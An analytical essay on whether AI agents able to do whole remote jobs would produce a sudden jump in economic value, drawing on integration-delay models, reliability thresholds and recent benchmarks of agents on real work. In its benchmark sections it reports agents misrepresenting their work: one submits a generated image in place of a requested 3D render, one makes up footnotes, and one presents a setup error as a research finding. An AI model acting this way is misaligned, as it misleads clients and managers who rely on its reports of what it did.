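1. Agents that can do whole remote jobs are on sale. Before that, steady growth is no evidence against the conclusion, and even a spectacular year for AI companies is not the jump he predicted.
2. Within about a year of their arrival, customers' savings rise by at least three years' worth of earlier progress. AI company revenue can stand in for savings where nobody has measured them.
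3. If revenue stays on trend, the price of AI work hasn't fallen steeply while the amount of it soared. If it has, the jump may have gone to customers.
4. Firms that made little use of earlier models gain about as quickly as firms that spent years integrating them. If only the second group gains, the old integration work is paying off, as it did in the factories of the 1920s, and premise 3 is wrong.
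5. Within a few years, output per hour rises clearly above its trend in industries with many office jobs. GDP follows as the people who used to do those jobs find other work, and the rise is more than data-centre construction or recovery from a recession can explain.

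## How value could jump while ability rises smoothly

Premise 4 is that firms take longer to integrate intermediate models than developers take to turn them into drop-in remote workers. Aschenbrenner thought this plausible but gave no figures. Whether economic value jumps depends on how long integration and development each take, and on how much more the drop-in worker can do than the tools it replaces. Some invented numbers help to show which of these matters most.

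### The race between integration and unhobbling

Suppose AI tools could yield 40 units of value a year, but firms need eight years to integrate them. The yield grows by 5 units each year and reaches 15 by the end of year 3. Developers then release a drop-in worker that could yield 100 units a year, and firms can adopt it within a year. The total yield rises from 15 to 100 in year 4. At the earlier rate, that 85-unit rise would have taken 17 years, so it passes the threshold of three years of progress in one.

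The drop-in worker may be only an ordinary step better than the model before it, but the time firms need to get value out of it drops abruptly from eight years to one.

The result looks quite different if either integration time changes:

| Yield at the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools take eight years, worker takes one | 5 | 10 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
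| Tools take two years, worker takes one | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Tools and worker both take eight years | 5 | 10 | 15 | 26 | 36 |

If firms can integrate the tools in two years, no backlog is left when the worker arrives. The yield then rises by 60 in year 4, which equals three years of progress at the pace of the first two years and barely qualifies as a jump. It rises this much because the tools are worth 40, the worker is worth 100, and nothing of intermediate value arrives between them.

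If the worker takes eight years to integrate, as a tool does, the yield grows by about 11 units a year after it arrives, which is twice the earlier rate but not a jump. Making the worker as hard to integrate as a tool reduces the rise in year 4 by 74 units, while clearing the backlog reduces it by 25, so premise 3 matters more than premise 4 in this example.

The *Takeoff speeds report*, which thanks Aschenbrenner among others for feedback, describes the same mechanism in general terms. It distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its impact grows. If adoption delays get shorter as AI gets more advanced, impact grows faster than capability. Impact can also grow more slowly, for instance if regulation holds back very capable AI and then loosens over several decades.

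### Reliability and the decision to delegate

A model only slightly better than the last one might suddenly be worth using because small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A gain of four percentage points per step therefore cuts failures from about 40 in every hundred tasks to about 10.

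Whether 60% or 90% is good enough depends on what it costs to check the work and what it costs when the work is wrong. Let M be the time a person needs to do the task, C the time to check the AI's attempt, and D any further time spent repairing the damage from a failure. If the AI succeeds with probability q and a person redoes the failures, delegating costs C + (1 − q)(M + D) on average. That is less than M when q is above

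(C + D) / (M + D)

Say the task takes the clerk an hour and checking the AI's work takes 15 minutes. If a failure does no damage, the AI is worth using as soon as it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If each failure also means four hours spent placating a customer, the break-even success rate rises to 85%, and at 24 hours it is 97%. A wholesaler might therefore let an AI draft letters years before letting it send them.

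The next table uses the four-hour figure and supposes that developers halve the error rate per step every year.

| Errors per step | Ten steps all correct | Time saved per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | None (the clerk does it) |
| 2.5% | 78% | None (the clerk does it) |
| 1.25% | 88% | 10 minutes |
| 0.63% | 94% | 27 minutes |
| 0.31% | 97% | 36 minutes |

For two years the firm gets nothing from a steadily improving model, and then it hands over every task of this kind. At the break-even point the firm is indifferent between the AI and the clerk, so its savings start at zero and grow from there. But the amount of work the AI does jumps at that point, and so does the developer's revenue if it charges by the task.

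*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a theory of how firms divide work between people and AI. In its model, a worker who gives a step to an AI checks each attempt until one succeeds. If a check takes time C and an attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected checking time is C/q, and the firm uses the AI when that is less than M, the time the step takes by hand. The firm can also let the AI run several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last. A chain needs fewer checks but fails if any step fails, so its expected checking time is the time for the final check divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

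One of their examples has a hard step that takes a person 6 units of time and an easy one that takes 8. They rate AI quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and work out the cheapest arrangement at each level:

- Below 0.50, the firm uses no AI and spends 14 units.
- From 0.50 to about 0.92, the AI does the easy step and a person checks it. The cost falls gradually from 14 to about 10.3.
- Above about 0.92, the AI does both steps and a person checks once at the end. The cost falls from about 10.3 to 4, which it reaches when the AI never fails.

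The last 0.08 of quality saves more than the 0.42 before it. Demirer and colleagues call the points where the best arrangement changes "reorganization thresholds". The benefit of each further improvement in the AI jumps at a threshold, though cost itself never drops abruptly there, as the invoice example shows. They regard this jump as a small-scale version of the productivity J-curve.

Chains can also include steps that the AI does badly. In another of their examples, the AI succeeds only 30% of the time at the middle of three steps, which a person could do more cheaply. Having the AI do all three is still cheaper overall, at 15.6 units instead of 35.4, because the first step is expensive to do by hand and stopping in the middle would break the chain. An AI could therefore take over a series of steps in a job while a test of its separate skills still showed a clear weakness.

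The theory probably underestimates the difficulty of checking long chains. It assumes that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step, and that the check always catches a failure. A manager can tell in a minute whether a reminder is polite, but not whether three weeks of work on a backlog rests on a mistake from the second day. The paper acknowledges that longer chains might take somewhat longer to check, and argues that its basic result still holds if the extra time is small enough. A manager is supposed to hear from a drop-in remote worker only occasionally, so whether the result holds for such a worker could depend on how much longer those checks take.

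There is some evidence that AI already takes over work in blocks of neighbouring steps. Demirer and colleagues combined data on the tasks people give to Claude with lists of the tasks in business processes and occupations. AI did neighbouring steps far more often than chance would predict, and it was more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also did the steps on either side. A language model supplied the order of tasks within occupations, but the pattern was similar in the business processes, whose order practitioners had documented. Demirer and colleagues didn't test how savings change when a better model comes out.

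### The last human task

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation helps only until the rest takes up most of the time. This principle, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to a job. If an AI does a share s of the work instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, the person's output per hour is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

| Share of the job automated | Output per hour of human work |
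| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times as much |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the automated share of a job from 90% to 95% adds more output per hour of human work than all the earlier automation did. Once the last human task is automated, human time no longer limits output. Automation could therefore advance steadily for years, with most of the economic gain appearing at the end.

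This holds only if there is demand for the extra output, and the wholesaler has no more than 2,000 reminders to send. For a firm with a fixed amount of work, each tenth of the clerk's $60,000 job is worth $6,000, whether it is automated first or last. Amdahl's law makes a late surge likely in software or research, where customers would buy much more at a lower price, but not in chasing invoices. Small offices are a partial exception, because a firm can't easily employ a tenth of a clerk and may keep paying her full salary until the last task is automated. A firm with ten clerks could keep one to do what the AI can't.

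Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the work that AI leaves to people to expand. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is one of two possible outcomes. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the day on strategy, and a cheaper, better service might bring in more clients. Or lawyers might just have less to do, and firms would need fewer of them.

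Amdahl's law treats the tasks in a job as separate amounts of time, but one badly done task often spoils the others. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, the value of the output depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the rest.

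An AI clerk might have ten essential skills, nine at 99% quality and one, perhaps judging when to stop pressing a customer, at 50%. If the value of its work is the product of these qualities, it produces 46% of the value of perfect work. Raising the weak skill to 99% would increase that to 90%. Average quality would rise only from 94% to 99%, which would look like modest progress on a benchmark, but the value of the AI working alone would nearly double.

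But the firm could always have had a person handle the difficult customers. If that person does so perfectly, the combined result is already 91%, and fixing the AI's weak skill saves only the person's wages for that one task. The late surge is therefore large only when a firm can't easily separate the weak task from the rest.

A job can't always be split efficiently between an AI and a person. Demirer and colleagues point out that work is easy to hand over at some points, such as when a design is finished, because a short explanation is enough. At other points, the next person has to reconstruct what the last one knew. They give the example of a professor who wipes the board, despite being paid a professor's wage, because finding someone else mid-lecture would cost more. In the wholesaler's office, a person who dealt only with difficult customers would have to read the correspondence behind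 each case, and might end up repeating half the AI's work.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have limited attention, so when a machine takes over one task, they can do the remaining ones better. Automating one task also changes the return on automating others, so a firm may have to adopt several changes together even when the technology improves smoothly, which favours a jump in value. But they also find that workers can earn more under partial automation, because their remaining tasks become more valuable. In that case, intermediate models already produce a good deal of value, and the drop-in worker has less left to add.

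### Waiting for the next model

Firms have a reason to delay integration when they expect it to get cheaper, and a stronger reason when the next model will make the work useless. The wholesaler's tool for chasing invoices takes 15 months to pay for itself, so a manager who expects to hire an AI clerk within a year shouldn't buy it. If she expects the clerk in two years, she should still buy it but drop any project that would take longer than two years to pay for itself.

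This widens the backlog just before drop-in workers arrive, so expecting a jump can help cause one. The effect is largest where integration is fairly quick. Suppose that, in the version of the race where tools take two years to integrate, managers see the worker coming and stop integrating after the first year. The yield stays at 20 and then goes to 100, a rise of 80 instead of 60. If tools take eight years and firms stop after one, the rise is 95 instead of 85, because firms would have gained little by the time the worker arrived even if they had continued.

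Waiting can also be a mistake. *AI 100 Meet the New Boss* predicts that a narrow agent designed with better models in mind will outperform fully general ones for a substantial period, though it expects everything built around current models to be a waste eventually, because a later model will write a better version on request. Some of the work keeps its value whatever comes next. If the wholesaler merges its three customer databases, an AI clerk will need the merged records as much as today's tool does. A sensible manager would merge the records now and put off building workflows around a particular tool.

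Most executives in Genpact's survey reported having agents in production, so most large firms do not seem to be holding back altogether. Managers may still be postponing the more expensive projects, but the survey suggests that waiting adds to the backlog without being its main cause.

### Jobs that cross the threshold at different times

All of this concerns a single job or firm. The economy has thousands of kinds of jobs, and the total value of agents would jump only if many of those jobs crossed their thresholds at about the same time.

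In the race, the worker became available for every job at once. Suppose instead that it becomes available for a tenth of the jobs each year for ten years. In year 4, the first tenth rises from 1.5 units to 10, a gain of 8.5, while the other nine-tenths keep integrating their tools and gain 4.5. The total rises by 13 units instead of 85. Those 13 units equal 2.6 years of progress at the earlier rate, and later years add less, so no single year stands out enough to count as a jump.

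If the worker takes N years to reach all the jobs, the total rises by 5 + 80/N units in the first year. With these numbers, that rise equals at least three years of progress only if the worker reaches all the jobs within eight years. If it took three years, the first-year rise would be about 32 units, or more than six years of progress. The sonic boom therefore requires the jobs to cross fairly close together, though not all at once.

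Thresholds are likely to vary widely between jobs. The break-even success rate ranged from 25% to 97% for the same hour of work, depending only on the cost of failure. *AI 100 Meet the New Boss* argues similarly that AI summaries are worse than useless until people can rely on them, but that they have several thresholds because people rely on them to different degrees. The order of the steps in a job also matters. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The cheapest arrangement uses no AI when the two kinds alternate, but when the suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total cost falls from 28 to about 24. Two jobs made up of identical steps could therefore cross their thresholds years apart.

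AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considers whether AI's value could jump when it overtakes humans. Since people do so much of the world's work, an AI slightly worse than a person would earn little and one slightly better would earn a great deal. AI Impacts finds this argument weak because people vary in skill, so there is no single human level to overtake, and because even compared with one person, the AI will be better at some tasks and worse at others. Its objection has an exception for cases where an employer must hire either the person or the machine. A drop-in remote worker that fills a vacancy is such a case, so the exception covers a good part of what Aschenbrenner had in mind, although the point about people varying in skill still applies.

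The same article gives an economic reason for value to rise more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such guns would be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers would gain little. By this reasoning, developers who can see a valuable threshold ahead will reach it early, at high cost, and the benefit will grow as the cost falls.

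The argument carries over to AI only in part. A developer might spend an enormous sum training the first drop-in worker, but it can then copy the worker for the price of the computing, and competition could bring the price customers pay close to that. AI Impacts replies that all software is like this. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at almost no cost, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Because everyone already has a player, people switch gradually. That is a good answer if most firms already have an AI clerk only slightly worse than the drop-in worker. If premise 2 is right, the slightly worse model exists but most firms haven't got it working. AI Impacts accepts that cheap copying could amplify a discontinuity that has some other cause, and an integration backlog could be such a cause.

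The first AIs that can fully replace a worker may also produce slightly more value than the worker did, because a machine that can match a person's strongest skill will usually be far better at others. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, for example, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts points out that people can usually use such strengths earlier, as drivers did with computer navigation. Speed is harder to use before full replacement. An AI that can draft 500 reminders in a minute helps a firm little while a clerk has to approve each one, but much more once that approval is no longer needed.

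### Christiano's case for gradual change

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues for gradual change on more general grounds. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains a running commentary on the essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and a conversation between the two. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable. He reasons that if it is worth raising a large sum now to train a world-changing system, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a lesser one and collect six months of enormous profits.

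His argument also applies directly to the sonic boom, though he made it six years before Aschenbrenner's essay. He says current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, but between them there will be AI that "takes an intermediate length of time to deploy". On this view, the integration time won't fall from eight years to one in a single release.

To rerun the race on that assumption, suppose developers release a new version every year, potentially worth 40, 55, 70, 85 and then 100 units. Each version is easier to integrate than the last, so firms close an eighth, a sixth, a quarter, a half and finally all of the gap between what they get from AI and what they could get. The value they get each year is then 5, 13, 28, 56 and 100 units. It still reaches 100 by year 5, but it roughly doubles each year, and the final year continues the trend. If developers released a version every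 six months and integration times were unchanged, the curve would have much the same shape and take about half as long. Fast progress in AI therefore doesn't produce a jump unless integration time falls abruptly.

Christiano's gradual change would still be very fast. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, no doubling since 1913 has been more than twice as fast as the one before. The report's best guess is that AI will bring a couple of doublings that are each three or four times as fast as the one before, and it puts the chance of one more than eight times as fast at over 20%.

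Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano's argument is that a forerunner can have 95% of the technology but less than 10% of the effect. He says no earlier company had nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and no cryptocurrency in the year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. A version of the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction, but it existed only an hour before the one that could. A forerunner can come five years or five days earlier, and Christiano's argument depends on a gap closer to years.

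This is a fair warning about the general principle, but it doesn't fit drop-in remote workers well. Developers have been selling intermediate products for years, and programmers already give these products work that would once have taken a team months. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly of things that either work or don't, whereas a firm can give an agent a tenth of a job, see how it does, and then give it more.

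Yudkowsky also doesn't expect a sonic boom. He thinks slow adoption comes mainly from regulation and bureaucracy, which a better product doesn't remove. Flawless translation software, for example, wouldn't open borders to foreign workers. He therefore expects world output to stay near its trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore human institutions ends it. This amounts to rejecting premise 3 for ordinary commercial AI, since he thinks regulation and bureaucracy would delay the adoption of even a very capable AI worker.

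Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything else, but neither expects useful but controllable AI to cause an economic jump. Together, their arguments imply that Aschenbrenner needs to show that some obstacle to adoption stays in place while models improve and then disappears for many jobs within a few years. The best candidate is the need for a person to check each step. But a firm can relax this requirement one task at a time, as GitHub did when it accepted agents' code that had passed its tests, so integration time is more likely to fall gradually than suddenly.

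### AI companies as their own first customers

Aschenbrenner could answer that none of this matters much, because AI companies can employ the drop-in workers themselves. These companies get new models before anyone else, and a grocery chain that refuses to use AI bookkeepers won't slow them down.

That supports his separate claim about AI research, but not the one about a sonic boom. AI companies employ a tiny share of the people who do remote work, so replacing their staff would save little relative to the size of the economy.

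Automated research could still bring a wider jump closer by making models good at many kinds of job in quick succession. If the arrivals in the race took five years instead of ten, and there were enough chips to run the workers, the first-year rise would go from 13 units to 21, which equals just over four years of earlier progress. It therefore matters less to other firms whether AI companies benefit first than whether the head start narrows the gap between the easiest and hardest jobs to automate.

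## How much of a remote worker's job agents can do

The tests closest to real work suggest that no agent on sale by December 2026 could do remote jobs in general. In July, the best agent completed about one in six freelance projects as well as a professional would, and in November no agent met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. Agents do much better on self-contained office tasks, and in software the strongest can complete about half of the tasks that take a person a working week.

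### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete paid projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

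The agent gets the brief and the files. Trained evaluators and subject experts then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so the evaluators judge each project as a whole. They agree with each other more than 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

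When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder and Import AI (2026) give the top rate as 16.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best rate today is probably higher.

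Better models account for only part of this sixfold rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised every draft as a demanding client would. Older models had weaker setups. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the other two. This hardly matters for the sonic boom argument, because better tools and scaffolding are part of unhobbling.

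If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every attempt, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professional. Actual spending was lower because many attempts stopped before reaching the limit, but it doesn't include the time someone needs to find the one acceptable project in six.

Checking an agent's work is hard to automate. When asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model but, instead of rendering it, submitted an attractive picture from an image generator. An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D file. An AI judge used by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did.

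The index also leaves out much remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with other people, work whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which users never see and evaluators can't easily inspect. So the low scores are better evidence about animators and architects than about programmers or invoice clerks.

### The same models on office tasks

Models score far higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built tasks from their own work in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Industry experts compare a model's work on these tasks with a professional's. In October 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work, and by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched it,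 according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). GPT-5.2's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%.

The freelance projects take people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier benchmarks, but length doesn't seem to be why agents fail, since they do no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones. They can produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

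The standard of acceptance probably matters more. A freelance client accepts or rejects the whole project, so an agent that produces an accurate floor plan but a malformed 3D model has failed. The kind of work also differs. Mazeika and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks concentrate on software, research and writing, where models are strongest, while freelancers are paid for a much wider range of work.

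Both tests supply nearly everything the agent needs, so missing context explains less of the gap between them than one might expect. It better explains the gap between either test and a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they had more context. At the wholesaler, someone has to supply that context, or the agent has to know whom to ask.

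GDPval has also become less useful for tracking progress, because models already match experts on it, which leaves little room to show that a new model is better. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Task length in human time

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

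1. Paid experts do each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR records how long they take.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and in most cases a program checks the result.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The later values below come from METR's data, as collected in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

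| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

The margins of error are wide, and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 could be anything from 5 to 61. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR (2026) were eight hours or longer, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements from a collection with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now manage tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

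That doesn't mean an agent can stand in for the clerk for a week, because it fails half the time on tasks of that length and succeeds 80% of the time only on far shorter ones. METR's tasks also have clear goals and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are for people new to the project, whom METR compares to freelancers or new hires. That is a fair comparison for a drop-in worker's first day, but an employee six months into the job would be quicker.

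Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. In February 2026, Epoch AI cited a finding that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to 24 to 60 minutes of work in ordinary office programs. The clerk spends most of her day in such programs, though the gap may have narrowed, since Astra is much better at using a computer than earlier models.

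An agent's failures are less random than one might expect from a 50% success rate. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm can use such an agent if it can find out which tasks the agent completes reliably.

Some doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was therefore a much bigger achievement than going from three minutes to 30. If anything, this makes the progress of the past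 two years more impressive than a steady doubling implies.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Few employees do such demanding tasks, but ordinary jobs also include decisions that no program can mark as right or wrong.

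### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI has tried handing over its own work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave agents three of his tasks, which he had picked partly because they looked difficult:

- Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed widely from the original's.
- Write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.
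- Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one of them and made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of the year, and a 50% chance by some point between late 2027 and early 2029. He expected his job to continue even after AI could do all three, because he would move on to work it still couldn't do.

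In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a larger version. Six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Epoch graded their work on the points it would look for in an employee's. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, where 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. Hong and colleagues call 65% a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

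Some of the errors would be serious if missed. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and finding the mistake required checking the experiment's setup.

Fable 5.1 did meet Epoch's standard on one task. It can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with those two models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its combined index of AI benchmarks.

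A handful of tasks at one research organisation is a narrow sample, and the graders were judging models that might replace them. But the right standard for a drop-in remote worker is whether an employer would use the work, and models that excel on most benchmarks still fall short of that standard here.

ORGWorld, a newer test, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of the time. That estimate is probably too harsh, because an agent may be able to repair Monday's mistake on Tuesday,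 as an employee can. Still, the worker Aschenbrenner describes would finish projects that take weeks on its own.

Drop-in remote workers in his sense therefore don't exist yet, except perhaps for some programming work with thorough tests. His rough date of 2027 could still prove right or wrong, and his conclusion hasn't really been tested yet.

### Surges or a steady rise

The size of any jump depends on whether AI becomes good enough for many jobs at about the same time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) contrasts two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, then does the same with the next group. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at most tasks at once.

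The two patterns look different on a graph of AI's success rate against the time that tasks take a person. If the curve is steep, there is a narrow band of tasks just beyond the model's reach, and a slightly better model suddenly manages them. If it is flat, a better model does a little better on everything. Mertens and colleagues estimate it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × L + d × Y

where p is the chance of success, L is the base-10 logarithm of the human time, and Y is the model's release date in years. The slope b shows how much harder longer tasks are, and d shows how much models improve each year.

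Their survey was unusually broad, with more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers across 6,648 tasks. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which AI might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned each task into specific assignments of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

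On average, 60% of the answers were acceptable, and 27% were better than an average worker's. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models succeeded more than 70% of the time. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The slope b was −0.27, whereas Mertens and colleagues get −1.08 from the data of Kwa and colleagues at METR. The table compares two hypothetical models with those slopes that both succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks.

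| Time the task takes a person | Success with METR's slope | Success with Mertens and colleagues' slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 34% | 53% |
| 100 hours | 15% | 47% |

METR's results had suggested surges because its curve was steeper. Mertens and colleagues checked several possible causes of the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope, and errors in the workers' estimates of task length would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap. They think the most likely cause is the kind of work tested. Most of METR's tasks have one definite goal, such as finding a particular bug, and a single wrong step can ruin the result, whereas a memo or a lesson plan can be acceptable in many forms.

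A less flattering explanation is that a 700-word answer can hardly contain the 20 hours of work that a worker may say an assignment would take, and a rater can't easily tell whether the analysis behind it would hold up. Mertens and colleagues reply that most answers were well below the length limit, and that a limit which hurt long tasks would have made the curve steeper. Their reply addresses answers that were visibly too short, but not mistakes that the raters couldn't see. Epoch found Astra's faulty experiment because its staff looked at how Astra had run it, whereas the survey's raters saw only the finished answer.

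Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, who open the files and inspect complete projects, also find that agents' success doesn't fall as projects get longer. This supports Mertens and colleagues' flat curve, which probably holds for a wide range of work even if the survey's success rates are too high.

### What each pattern means for a jump

In the clerk's case, the success rate needed to make delegating worthwhile ranged from 25% to 97%, depending on the cost of a failure. The time AI takes to improve from 25% to 97% is a rough guide to how far apart in time different jobs would become worth delegating.

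With METR's figures, going from 25% to 97% takes just over four years. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so with a slope of −1.08, the annual improvement d is also about 1.08. The left-hand side of the equation has to rise by 4.6. In Mertens and colleagues' survey, the task length that models can handle at a given success rate doubles even faster, every 2.7 months. But the curve is so flat that d is only about 0.36, and the same increase takes nearly 13 years.

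In the earlier race between integration and unhobbling, the drop-in worker had to reach all jobs within about eight years for its arrival to count as a jump. That is possible if progress follows METR's pattern, but not if it follows the survey's, so the shape of progress can matter as much as its speed. The calculation is crude, since it treats jobs as single tasks, assumes that they differ only in the reliability they require and takes the threshold from an invented example.

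Gradual improvement across many tasks could still change work quickly. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to give acceptable answers on 88% to 97% of their tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Calling it an upper bound seems too confident, since the newest models they tested date from August 2025 and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixfold since October 2025. They also stress that their survey measures how well AI does when given all the information it needs, which may be difficult or expensive to provide in a real firm.

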